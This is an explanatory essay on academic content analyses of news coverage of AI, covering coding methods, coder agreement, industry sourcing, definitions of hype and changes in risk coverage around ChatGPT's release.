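# What Academic Content Analyses Show About News Coverage of AI and Its Risks

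## How do researchers measure AI news, and what did the first long study find?

People who do not build artificial intelligence (AI) learn much of what they know about it from the news. Since 2016 researchers have studied that news using content analysis. They collect hundreds or thousands of articles, label each one by fixed rules, and count the labels. From the counts they estimate how much the press writes about AI, whether it presents the technology as promising or worrying, whom it quotes, and which dangers it mentions. Sanguinetti (2025), in *The coverage of AI in the news media*, reviewed 55 such studies published since 2020 and found that interest had grown every year from 2021. The larger question is whether the news covers the risks of AI well or distorts them, and how far these studies can answer it depends on how the counting works.

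### From an archive to a percentage

*Content Analysis in Mass Communication* (Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken, 2002) quotes Bernard Berelson's 1952 definition of content analysis as an "objective, systematic, and quantitative description" of the manifest, or surface, content of communication. Counting articles that contain the word "robot" fits this definition easily, but judging whether an article sounds hopeful about robots fits less well because somebody has to interpret the text. Many of the difficulties in this field come from that need for interpretation.

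Researchers first assemble a corpus, the set of articles to analyse, by choosing outlets, search words and a study period. The study period is the range of dates when the articles were published, and it may end years before the study appears. For *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) searched 12 news organisations for articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 that contained "artificial intelligence" or "AI". They found 48,201, but only 8,924 were about AI. The others mentioned it in passing or matched by accident, such as stories about the airline Air India.

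Researchers can remove false matches afterwards, but they never see the articles that their search words miss. King, Lam and Roberts, in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, found that people are very bad at choosing search words, although every later result depends on the choice. Barberá, Boydstun and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Text Classification of News Articles*, wanted to measure the tone of *New York Times* reporting on the economy. They tried two reasonable ways of selecting the relevant articles and got radically different sets.

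Researchers then choose a unit to label (an article, a paragraph or a sentence) and write down what each label means. Many labels describe tone, which is whether a text presents AI as good or bad, hopeful or worrying. Others describe the frame, the angle from which a story presents its subject. Robert Entman defined framing in 1993 as selecting some aspects of a subject and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a certain view of the problem, its cause, its morality or its remedy. A story about diagnostic software in a hospital might have an economic frame (the savings) or a moral one (who answers for a wrong diagnosis), and with either frame it could present the software as good or bad.

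Trained coders, crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) or software can then apply the labels. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (2021) compared these options on the tone of Dutch economic headlines. Trained coders and crowd workers did best, and machine learning came second. Word lists, which score a text by its positive and negative words, performed far below an acceptable level. The comparison predates labelling by large language models, which recent researchers, including Piper and Pearman, use.

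Whoever does the labelling, someone has to check it. One check is coder agreement, how often people who label the same text independently give it the same label. The simplest measure is the percentage of matching decisions, and it flatters the coders. Two people who choose at random between two labels will match half the time. The problem gets worse when one label is much more common than the other. In an example from Lombard and colleagues, two coders each answer "yes" for 90 of 100 items, and they match on 82. But two people who each said "yes" 90% of the time at random would also be expected to match on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

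kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is zero. Labels for rare risks have the same problem, since coders can agree on nearly every article just by answering "no". Lombard and colleagues report, as rules of thumb, that everyone accepts a score of 0.90, that 0.80 is enough in most situations, and that researchers often accept 0.70 in exploratory work, with more lenient limits for kappa.

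Coders can also agree with each other and still be wrong, so researchers compare their labels with a carefully checked reference set. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, and recall is the share of true cases that coders find. A coder who flags only the most blatant cases will have high precision and low recall.

### A percentage of what?

The last step is to count, and the result depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose a newspaper prints 100,000 articles in a year. Of these, 1,000 are about AI, 200 of the AI articles mention some harm, and 20 of those 200 mention human extinction. Extinction then appears in 0.02% of all articles, 2% of AI articles and 10% of AI articles that mention harm. All three figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one will get a very different impression depending on which it is. Trends can also point in opposite directions. If the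 paper prints 4,000 AI articles the next year and 40 of them mention extinction, the number that mention it has doubled, but their share of AI articles has halved.

Figures for tone also need a baseline. Piper and Pearman estimated that a North American article about AI had a 33.1% chance of being negative, far above the other regions they studied. For North American articles that turned up in their search but were about something else, the figure was 40.8%. The negative tone therefore looks more like the way North American newspapers write about most things than like hostility to AI.

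How often a risk appears in the news also doesn't show whether journalists give it the right amount of attention. To judge that, researchers need a separate measure of the risk, such as death statistics. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared US death statistics for 2023 with articles from three large outlets. Among the 15 causes compared, heart disease and cancer made up 56% of deaths and 7% of coverage, while homicide and terrorism got more than half the coverage. Even so, Our World in Data does not think coverage should match deaths exactly, since a newspaper that wrote constantly about heart disease and kidney failure would soon go out of business. No comparable statistics exist for the risk that people lose control of AI.

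Measuring accuracy takes a different design. Wührl, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings*, paired 800 findings from scientific papers with reports of the same findings in news stories or tweets. Raters with a degree in or near the field then judged both versions. The stated level of certainty changed in 60% of pairs and the causal claim in 54%. In computer science, 43.5% of the reports sounded more certain than the paper, the highest share of the four fields. Agreement between raters on individual sentences was low (kappa was only about 0.2), so some of the apparent changes between paired sentences will be noise. Showing that coverage is inaccurate still requires this kind of comparison, because counting how often a risk appears doesn't measure accuracy.

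### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

The first long study of AI news, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017), illustrates most of these choices. Ethan Fast of Stanford University and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research posted it in 2016 and published it the next year. They started with every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and late spring 2016, more than 3 million in all. They kept the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", which left more than 8,000 paragraphs.

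The researchers had crowd workers label paragraphs because a single sentence that mentions "its advancement" may not show that "it" is AI, and a worker reading a whole article may miss the relevant passage. Three workers labelled each paragraph, at $0.15 a task and $3,825 in total. The workers used five-point scales to rate the paragraph's relevance to AI and its attitude to AI's future, from pessimistic to optimistic. They also answered yes-or-no questions about specific hopes, such as better healthcare, and specific concerns, such as military uses, lost jobs and humans losing control of powerful AI systems.

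Fast and Horvitz measured the amount of AI coverage by dividing the number of AI articles each year by the total number of articles the newspaper published. This share fell after 1987, when enthusiasm and funding for the field declined in what researchers call an AI winter. It reached its low in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Fast wrote on the technology site HackerNoon that the share in 2016 was more than four times that of 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period.

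The study measured each hope and concern as a share of AI articles only. The share expressing concern about loss of control of AI was more than three times as large in the most recent years as in the 1980s. Worries about AI's ethics and about jobs also grew, as did hopes for healthcare and education. Complaints that AI was making too little progress peaked in 1988 and then declined.

The newspaper's coverage could stay optimistic while fear of losing control became more common because the study measured attitude and concerns separately. Attitude is an overall rating, but a concern counts if even one paragraph mentions it, so an article full of praise for medical software can include a warning near the end. A rare concern can also become much more common without changing the overall tone. For example, if an early year had 100 AI articles, with 60 optimistic, 25 pessimistic and one about loss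 of control, and a later year had 400, with 240 optimistic, 100 pessimistic and 12 about loss of control, the share about loss of control would have tripled while the shares of optimistic and pessimistic articles stayed the same. The reasons for pessimism can change too. An article from 1988 might be gloomy because AI did not work, and one from 2015 because it might work too well.

### How well the findings hold up

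The rise in coverage is the firmest result because it needs little interpretation. Workers agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was related to AI. But the study used the same three search terms for all thirty years while the field's vocabulary changed, so it missed articles about "expert systems" or "machine learning" that used none of those terms. Some of the growth may come from journalists starting to use "AI" for things they used to call something else.

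Workers' agreement on optimism versus pessimism was 70%, the minimum that researchers tolerate in exploratory work, and this figure was not corrected for chance. If workers picked "optimistic" two or three times as often as "pessimistic", as the article totals suggest, chance alone would produce 56% to 63% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.2 to 0.3, which is poor. An article also counted as optimistic if its average was even slightly above the midpoint of the scale. But random mistakes in both directions pull a ratio towards one to one, so careless labelling alone cannot have produced the surplus of optimism. The surplus is probably real, though its exact size is doubtful.

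The loss-of-control trend is based on less data. Fast and Horvitz found only 231 mentions in thirty years, fewer than eight a year on average, and their "1980s" cover only four years. With so few mentions, a handful of articles can change the trend substantially. For example, if the early share were based on four articles, two more would have reduced the increase from threefold to twofold.

Because the concerns were so rare, Fast and Horvitz counted a paragraph as expressing one if at least one worker said it did. To measure the errors this caused for one concern, military applications, they read every paragraph flagged this way. The last two columns below convert their results to counts per 100 flagged paragraphs.

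| Votes required | Precision | Recall | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 81 | 19 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.59 | about 48 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.18 | about 15 | 0 |

Requiring votes from two of the three workers made every label correct but missed two in five of the true cases. Accepting a single vote caught all of them, though about a fifth of the labels were wrong. Fast and Horvitz acknowledge in a footnote that this perfect recall is partly an artefact, because nobody checked the paragraphs that all three workers had passed over, so true recall may be lower. They did not publish the same test for loss of control, which is a vaguer idea than a military robot. If 81% of those labels were also correct, about 44 of the 231 mentions were false.

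If such errors were spread evenly over the years, they would add the same small amount to every year's share and make the relative growth look smaller than it was. But an article was counted if even one of its paragraphs had a vote, so articles with longer discussions of AI had more chances to receive a mistaken vote. If articles in 2015 gave AI more paragraphs than articles in 1987 did, part of the increase comes from this counting rule.

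Fast and Horvitz relied on one newspaper, the *New York Times*, for a fair reason: they knew of no other source that went back so far. Others followed them. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, counted six of the most comprehensive studies in which the *Times* was the dominant source, and pointed out that the wider public tends to read free websites. The Reuters Institute's 2018 study used British outlets instead. Of the 55 studies in Sanguinetti's review, 23 looked only at English-speaking media.

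Fast and Horvitz tried to test their result outside the *Times*. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples, on the newspaper's loss-of-control labels and ran it on every Reddit post from 2010 to 2015 that mentioned "artificial intelligence". In a check of 100 posts, its precision was 0.8, and the share of posts about loss of control rose much as it had in the newspaper. This makes it less likely that the trend was a quirk of one newsroom. But the Reddit posts cover only the last few years of the thirty-year period, and the classifier was trained on the same one-vote labels. Reddit users also read and discuss the news, so the two sources are not independent.

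The replication matters because Fast and Horvitz use the newspaper as a proxy for the "public perception" in their study's title. Polls from 2015 and 2016 gave them some support, since they also showed more optimism than pessimism, along with growing fear. But a newspaper's text records what its journalists and their sources said, which readers may ignore or disagree with. Sanguinetti notes a lack of research connecting coverage to public perception.

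Surveys, which measure opinion directly, give some reason to doubt that the tone of news coverage mirrors the public mood. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 37% of US adults in 2021 were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 18% were more excited than concerned. By June 2026 the figures were 52% and 9%. These surveys don't cover the years that Fast and Horvitz studied, so they cannot refute that study's findings. But Sanguinetti found media portrayals of AI to be predominantly positive, while more of the public was concerned than excited. The same review also found critical and ethical perspectives becoming more prominent, which is more consistent with the growth in public concern.

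## How far do companies shape AI news, and does that produce hype?

Company influence may help explain Sanguinetti's finding that media portrayals of AI are mostly positive. Companies build most AI products, announce them, and employ people to talk to journalists about them. Researchers have studied this influence by counting what prompts AI stories and whom journalists quote. Some have also asked whether it produces hype, meaning language that makes very large positive promises for a technology.

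### Who supplies the stories and the quotes?

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), a much-cited study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, analysed 760 articles that six mainstream British outlets published between January and August 2018. A company's product, announcement or initiative prompted nearly 60% of the news articles. Industry also supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice the academic share and six times the government share. Right-leaning outlets wrote more about economics and geopolitics, and left-leaning ones more about ethics and discrimination.

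Brennen and colleagues concluded that journalists often amplified companies' self-interested claims, presented AI as a solution to problems from cancer to coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best one. They based this conclusion on their reading of the articles. Counts of pegs and sources can't show it, since even a scathing review of a new phone has an industry peg. Company leaders can also raise alarm about AI. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, was warning at the time that AI could threaten humanity, and 88 of the articles (12%) referred to him. The study also didn't compare AI coverage with coverage of other subjects. Car reviews probably quote plenty of carmakers, so 33% may be normal for news about companies' products.

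*UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, the Reuters Institute's announcement of the study, gave the 33% as the share of articles based on industry sources, but the researchers had counted individual sources. These shares can differ widely. If every article quoted one executive, one professor and one politician, industry would supply 33% of the sources and appear in 100% of the articles.

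Academics made up about 17% of the sources, and some of them have ties to companies. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019) counted how often major news outlets had mentioned the 150 most cited academic AI specialists in Britain and the 150 most cited in the United States since 1980. The 16% with an industry affiliation received 64.8% of the mentions but only 18.3% of the academic citations. Company press offices may explain part of the difference. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day, and some reporters admitted to writing regularly from press releases. But companies also hire researchers who are already famous, so in some cases the attention may have come before the job. The 64.8% share also depends on very few people, since 12 of the 300 researchers received 64.1% of all mentions.

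A later study, *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025), counts journalists as well as their sources. It covers articles from November 2020 to November 2022 in one quality newspaper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. In the 1,588 articles that offered some view of AI, trained coders labelled every frame and noted who voiced it. Journalists voiced 62.6% of the frames, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians 3.2%, so a count of quoted sources would miss most of the interpretation. Without the journalists, business has about 36% of the remaining frames and science about 31%. The business share is close to the 33% in the British study, but scientists have a much larger share than academics had there.

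Zai and colleagues also used software to identify speakers, which put politicians at 32.8% and journalists at only 14.6%. The program searched for names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, so it missed most reporters, who rarely name themselves in their own stories. It also counted politicians who did something but said nothing about AI. The software results alone would therefore have suggested that politicians lead the debate, although they hardly speak in it.

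Few studies count the sources quoted in AI news published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Barakat, a researcher at a public-interest firm, studied a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. Barakat does not give the number of articles, and the sample included one only loosely about AI, a report on the social network X's lawsuit against a group that studies online hate.

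Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, counted articles instead of people. Of their 208 articles from three US dailies, 155 quoted at least one person who worked for a company. The results look wildly different until the denominators stand next to them:

| Study | Articles from | Business share | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and colleagues | UK, January–August 2018 | 33% | Individual sources |
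| Zai and colleagues | Four countries, November 2020–November 2022 | 13% | All frames, including journalists' own |
| Zai and colleagues, without journalists | The same | about 36% | Frames that other people voiced |
| Vicsek and colleagues | US, July 2021–June 2022 | 75% | Articles with at least one company source |
| Barakat | *New York Times*, January–March 2024 | 67% | People quoted |

Business is the largest group of outside voices in each of these counts. But the counts can't show whether its share grew between 2018 and 2024, because those from different years cover different outlets and use different units.

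### Do company sources make the news more positive?

Vicsek and colleagues tested this most directly. They analyzed articles with AI as a central topic, published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Coders recorded whether benefits or costs dominated each article and whether it quoted invested sources, meaning people with a stake in the AI product under discussion. These include a university researcher who talks about her own system, even though she doesn't work for a company.

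| Whom the article quotes | Articles | Benefits dominate | Costs dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested sources and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

The difference between 71% and 12% is too large to be an accident of the sample, although the 12% represents only five articles. But it doesn't prove that the sources cause the tone, because a story's subject can affect both. A product launch is usually good news, and a reporter covering one will naturally call the company. An investigation into biased software is bad news, and the reporter will look for victims, regulators and critics.

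A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose newspapers print 100 stories about launches, 80% of them positive, and 100 investigations, 10% of them positive, and that these rates stay the same whoever the reporter quotes. If 80 of the launch stories and 10 of the investigations quote only the company, then 65 of the 90 company-only stories will be positive (72%), compared with 25 of the other 110 (23%). This gap of nearly 50 points comes entirely from the mix of story types, since the choice of sources has no effect on tone in this example.

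Tone varies with the subject. Piper and Pearman found that North American AI coverage from 2022 to 2024 was generally more positive in stories involving healthcare, semiconductors or finance, and more negative in those involving politics, entertainment or law. To separate the effect of sources from the effect of subjects, researchers would have to compare stories about the same event that quote different people.

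Coverage also differed between newspapers. Benefits dominated 58% of the articles in the *Wall Street Journal*, 38% in the *New York Times* and 29% in the *Washington Post*. Among articles that quoted only invested sources, costs still dominated 38% of those in the *New York Times*, compared with 7% of those in the *Wall Street Journal*. When Vicsek and colleagues read such articles closely, they found that the journalists had added their own criticism.

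Company quotes can't be the only source of the optimism about AI in the eight newspapers that Zai and colleagues studied. The most common frame was progress (35.5%), which covers the everyday uses and harms of AI, followed by scientific and technical uncertainty (16%) and economic consequences (13.1%). Ethics and morality was the least common of the six frames they had defined. Where a frame allowed a position for or against AI, the coders mostly found positions in favour, from journalists as well as from people in business.

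Like the coders, the software found progress to be the most common frame, but it again disagreed with them on positions, finding more against AI than for it. It judged positions by the emotional charge of words that occur together, so it could misread a hopeful story about cancer diagnosis, which contains a lot of gloomy words. The coders' result deserves more trust here, though their agreement on frames was only moderate (a chance-corrected score of 0.70).

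Zai and colleagues also seem to contradict Vicsek and colleagues about politicians. In the three US dailies, costs dominated 63% of the 35 articles that quoted politicians or officials. In the four-country study, politicians mostly spoke of AI as progress that would bring economic benefits. This may be partly because Vicsek and colleagues labelled whole articles, while Zai and colleagues labelled what each speaker said. An article about a failed government algorithm can be mostly about costs even if the minister quoted in it defends the technology. For companies too, an article's overall tone is weak evidence of what their representatives said.

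### What counts as hype?

An article can be favourable without being hype. Vicsek and colleagues speak of a hype phase only if extravagantly positive language is prominent and coverage is increasing. They use the term "massive-scale hype" when the topic also takes up a large part of all news.

They found no hype phase in 2021–22 on this definition. The three newspapers' AI coverage had fallen since its 2019 peak but was still far above the level of the early 2010s, so whether it counts as rising depends on the starting year. The articles' language was clearer evidence. Few articles called AI revolutionary, game-changing or the like, usually in one or two sentences connected to somebody invested in the product. Statements that AI had fallen short of earlier promises were more common, and some articles were about little else. One, in the *New York Times*, described how IBM had given up its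 grand plans for Watson, its best-known AI system. Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment. The *Wall Street Journal*, the most favourable of the three, used no more hype language than the others and ran several pieces attacking AI hype.

This definition covers the language and amount of coverage, not whether a promise was false. Sober language can also mislead. In June 2022, for example, the *Wall Street Journal* reported researchers' advice that it was time to reset expectations for AI. ChatGPT came out five months later, and the advice now looks mistaken.

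In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) analysed 240 British articles about generative AI, which produces text, images or audio. The articles were published from March to December 2023, after ChatGPT's release. She listed words for each theme, searched the articles for them, and checked every match by hand to remove those where the writer denied or questioned the idea. Words from the "Revolutionary" list, such as "transform" and "breakthrough", appeared in 63.8% of the articles, compared with 32.1% of 248 articles about big data.

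Coverage surged in 2023, so the condition of rising attention holds. It is harder to tell whether the language also became more exaggerated, because this 63.8% and the "small number" from the year before ChatGPT come from very different measures. Graves-Sandriman counted an article if it contained a single word from the list, so a warning that AI could "transform" online fraud might qualify. Vicsek and colleagues asked coders to find extremely positive or grandiose expectations. They also studied three prestigious American dailies, while Graves-Sandriman's British articles came from 35 national and regional sources. Graves-Sandriman coded the articles alone, so there is no coder agreement to check. Her comparison with big data is safer because she used the same method for both, and it suggests that journalists wrote about generative AI in more dramatic terms.

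Dramatic language appeared alongside worry. The generative AI articles contained more positive than negative words, but they gave substantially more attention to concerns than to benefits. The main concerns were misinformation and a threat to human existence. Some scholars use "doomsday hype" for predictions of catastrophe that assume a huge growth in AI's abilities. If such predictions count as hype, a frightening article can be as much hype as an advertisement. Vicsek and colleagues counted only positive expectations, which made little difference in 2021–22 because the newspapers they studied rarely mentioned catastrophic threats, but could change the result a great deal for 2023.

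### Uncritical or cautious?

Rasmus Nielsen, a co-author of the 2018 British study, reads the research as a whole quite differently from Vicsek and colleagues, who found a cautious press that concentrated on what AI could do at the time. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, an essay he wrote as director of the Reuters Institute, he describes coverage as "industry-led and generally positive, even uncritical". He relies on his institute's work, a Canadian report that found few critical voices in established media, and a review by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues of 30 studies, most of which found largely positive evaluations of AI. In *Freezing out*, the Canadian researchers Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) similarly ask why established media do not normally convey the controversies about AI that appear in research.

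Some of this disagreement comes from the years studied. Nielsen acknowledges that most of his evidence predates the boom in generative AI. The British articles come from 2018, when interest in AI was climbing, and the American ones from a year when interest had dipped. More recent evidence suggests that "uncritical" is a poor description of the coverage, at least in North America. Piper and Pearman used language models to summarize the moral of each AI story from 2022 to 2024, and the words that set North American stories apart included "skepticism", "exploitation" and "greed".

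The choice of outlets matters at least as much. Benefits dominated in 46% of the 208 articles in the American study, and costs in 37%. Excluding the *Wall Street Journal* reverses the result, with benefits at 34% and costs at 46%. Coverage in the *Wall Street Journal* alone would have looked closer to Nielsen's description. Vicsek and colleagues themselves warn that the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* may be more critical than other media.

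Researchers also choose different articles from the same outlets. Brennen, Howard and Nielsen argued in *What to expect when you're expecting robots* (2022), a follow-up on British news, that journalists' choice of sources and comparisons built up the expectation of a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that together could solve nearly any problem. Vicsek and colleagues note that this study covered only texts about the future. In their own sample, 90% of the articles focused on the present. About 41% compared the present with the future, and most of those expected AI to improve, at least in some respects. Selecting only articles about the future would have made the same three newspapers look more enthusiastic.

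Finally, Nielsen uses "hype" more broadly. He complains that journalists often take claims about AI at face value, which they can do without using superlatives. If a reporter calmly repeats a company's accuracy figure for its medical software without asking who tested it, Nielsen would say this contributes to hype, but coders looking for grandiose expectations would not mark it. Counting such cases would require checking companies' claims to journalists against independent evidence, which none of these studies did systematically.

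## Has AI news become more negative, and did ChatGPT change it?

Researchers already disagreed about whether AI news was becoming more negative before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Some found coverage growing more critical, while others found a steady tone or no hostility. Researchers who studied the months after the release agree that journalists wrote much more about AI's dangers, although in most counts there was still more positive coverage than negative.

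### Conflicting trends before ChatGPT

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, sampled 399 articles that five US papers published between January 2009 and September 2018. Their coders found a larger number of negative articles in the later years, especially in 2018, but the total number of articles was also growing quickly, so this doesn't show that the average article became more negative. The share of articles that discussed ethics is more informative. It rose from 8.1% in 2017 (about 10 of 123) to 26.8% in 2018 (about 38 of 142). But an article about ethics can be favourable, such as one that described how AI could help to fight the wildlife trade.

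Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, studied 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, *Wired* and *Gizmodo*. Their software scored each article by how close its words were in meaning to a list of positive and negative words. The scores became more negative over time, and the two newspapers scored slightly lower than the two technology outlets. The researchers checked by hand the software's topic and risk labels for 210 articles but report no such check for tone. One of the most common negative words was "bias", which would also appear in a hopeful article about making software fairer.

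*Tracing the Legitimacy of Artificial Intelligence* (Korneeva and Salge, 2022) reports a steadier tone in 2,543 *New York Times* articles from 1980 to 2020. On average, 5.2% of the words were positive and 2.3% negative, and neither share showed an overall trend. The study used word lists, which did badly in the comparison of methods on Dutch headlines. Such lists count every positive or negative word in an article, including those that have nothing to do with AI, and they can't show whether the reasons for negative coverage have changed.

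Garvey and Maskal (2020), in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence*, tested the claim that negative news and pictures from the *Terminator* films are to blame for public worry about AI. They ran Google's sentiment software on news from 1956 to 2018 and found no evidence that the coverage was negative. This doesn't contradict Nguyen and Hekman, since coverage can become more critical and still be positive on balance. Fast and Horvitz found a similar pattern in the newspaper they studied, where fears about AI grew while coverage remained mostly optimistic.

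The choice of outlets also affects the results. *Partisan Media Sentiment Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of 7,840 articles, found liberal-leaning American media more averse to AI than conservative-leaning media, mainly because they were more concerned about AI magnifying social biases. Coverage also became more negative after the death of George Floyd in May 2020. A corpus drawn largely from the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* will contain more of this concern than one with a wider political range.

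AI news may also have followed a general decline in the tone of news. According to *Longitudinal analysis of sentiment and emotion in news media headlines*, headlines in popular US outlets became more negative between 2000 and 2019 whatever their subject. To show that journalists had become more negative about AI in particular, researchers would need to find that the tone of AI news declined more steeply than that of other news.

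### The six months before and after the launch

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's launch with coverage in the six months after it. They searched 18 heavily visited English-language news sites without paywalls (eight American, five British and five Indian), including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and the *Times of India*. They found 5,846 articles that mentioned AI, with 49,120 sentences about it.

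They then used software trained on FrameNet, a database of labelled examples, to label semantic frames in these sentences. A semantic frame is a type of situation that a word calls up, with roles for the people and things involved. It differs from a news frame, which is the angle of a whole story. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" calls up the frame "Warning". The software labels the artists as the "Speaker" and the use of AI-generated images as the "Topic".

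An ordinary sentiment score measures how negative a sentence is, without recording who is warning whom about what. A frame label can identify the warning but doesn't show whether the journalist agrees with it, so an article that mocks the warning would get the same label as one that endorses it.

The researchers picked the common frames related to danger, including crime, weapons and deception. They read 400 randomly chosen sentences with such a frame, 200 from each period, and recorded whether AI was the source of the danger, a protection against it, or neither. Two people coded the sentences separately and agreed on more than 75% of them.

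| Measure | Six months before | Six months after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI articles a month | 132 | 842 | 6.4 times |
| Share of articles with a danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% | 1.2 times |
| Articles with a danger frame a month | about 50 | about 377 | 7.6 times |
| Articles without one a month | about 82 | about 465 | 5.7 times |
| Danger frames as a share of all frames | 1.76% | 2.19% | 1.2 times |
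| Danger sentences with AI as the source (two coders) | 35% and 31% | 64% and 67.5% | about 2 times |

Most of the growth in articles about danger came from the growth in AI news as a whole. If the share with a danger frame had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 317 such articles a month. Volume alone therefore accounts for about 268 of the 327 additional articles a month, or 82%. Even if journalists had kept writing about AI as before, a regular reader of these sites would have seen far more articles both with and without a danger frame.

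The study's abstract reports a tenfold increase in media attention, but the monthly averages show an increase of just over sixfold. The researchers collected the articles through Google and mention signs that it favours recent pages, which could exaggerate the growth.

The rise from 37.7% to 44.8% is weaker evidence than it looks, because an article counts if just one of its sentences about AI has a danger frame, and the later articles mentioned AI more often (11.8 times on average, up from 8.8). If each mention had the same chance of coming with a danger frame in both periods, about 5% to match the earlier figure, the later figure would be 47%, which is higher than the actual 44.8%. Danger frames probably cluster in certain articles, so the true effect of the extra mentions would be smaller, but the rise alone still can't show that the language changed.

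The share of all frames that were danger frames doesn't have this problem, and it rose by about a quarter. The mix also changed, with the share of "Warning" frames tripling and the share of "Risky situation" frames nearly doubling. "Predicament" frames, which the software mostly attached to the word "problem", became less common.

The 400 sentences give the clearest sign of a change. AI was the source of danger in about a third of those from before ChatGPT's launch and about two thirds of those from after it. Combined with the growth in danger frames, this suggests that language presenting AI itself as dangerous became about two and a half times as common, relative to other language in sentences about AI. The estimate is rough, partly because the coders could often tell which period a sentence came from, for example when it mentioned ChatGPT. But careless coding alone is unlikely to explain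 a change of this size.

The shift came from sentences about two kinds of danger. Some described fraud and abuse with the new tools, from cheating in school exams to convincing email scams. Others mentioned danger without specifying it, in phrases such as "AI risks". The share of sentences mentioning unspecified danger rose from 13% to 28% of the sample by one coder's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's.

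### Other evidence from the same months

In *An Alien in the Newsroom*, Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024) studied 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers in five countries over almost exactly the same twelve months. The number of headlines grew from 273 in the first half-year to 1,409 in the second, a 5.2-fold increase that supports the lower estimate of growth. May 2023 had ten times as many headlines as November 2022, so a tenfold figure can also be right if it compares single months. Negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%, but positive headlines still outnumbered negative ones.

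Sanguinetti and Palomo thought "positive" and "negative" were poor categories for AI news, so they built an index of "AI anxiety" from nine features of a headline. These include AI as the subject of the sentence, verbs that normally describe people, the future tense, and mentions of dangers such as AI escaping human control. The index rose 11% overall, with a 61% rise in the five regional papers and a 7% fall in the five national ones.

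The index measures less than its name suggests. A cheerful headline such as "ChatGPT will plan your next holiday" (an invented example) has several of the features that raise the score. The 61% increase is also larger than the increase in any of the four regional papers whose changes the researchers discuss (16% to 59%), probably because the mix of papers changed. *La Voz de Galicia*, the lowest-scoring of the ten, published 79 AI headlines before the launch, far more than the other regional papers, and its output only doubled. The output of the *Manchester Evening News*, the highest-scoring, grew 27-fold. This shift would have raised the regional average even if neither paper had changed its style.

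The same thing could have happened in the larger study. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles that Ryazanov and colleagues collected predate the launch, and the Indian sites' coverage grew about tenfold, so their comparison is partly between different groups of outlets. If these outlets wrote about danger more than *Forbes*, which had covered AI the most before the launch, the average would have risen even if no outlet had changed how it wrote about AI. Comparing each site's coverage before and after the launch would show whether this happened.

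Some studies cover only the months after ChatGPT's release, so they can't show whether coverage became more negative. Roe and Perkins analysed 671 British headlines about ChatGPT and AI from January to May 2023. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, they found many headlines sensational and full of warnings, with just 13% about helpful or otherwise positive uses. Headlines also have to attract readers, so they may sound more alarming than the articles themselves.

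In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) examined 74 Swedish opinion pieces by outside writers, published up to October 2023. Of these, 31 centred on short-term risks, 11 on long-term or hypothetical risks, and 32 on no risk. After ChatGPT's release, the number of pieces about short-term risks grew most, while the number about long-term risks grew more modestly. Again, these are counts rather than shares, and the debate was growing overall. Academics wrote eight of the 11 pieces about long-term risks, so a handful of active writers could affect the result.

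### Was ChatGPT the cause?

Ryazanov and colleagues compare two half-years and don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT changed the coverage. Other events in the second half-year could also have affected it. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, published an open letter, signed by researchers and company heads, calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models, the type of system behind ChatGPT. Reports on such a letter naturally contain words like "warn" and "risk". The well-known statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war came out on 30 May 2023, one day before the study period ended, so it can hardly have affected the figures.

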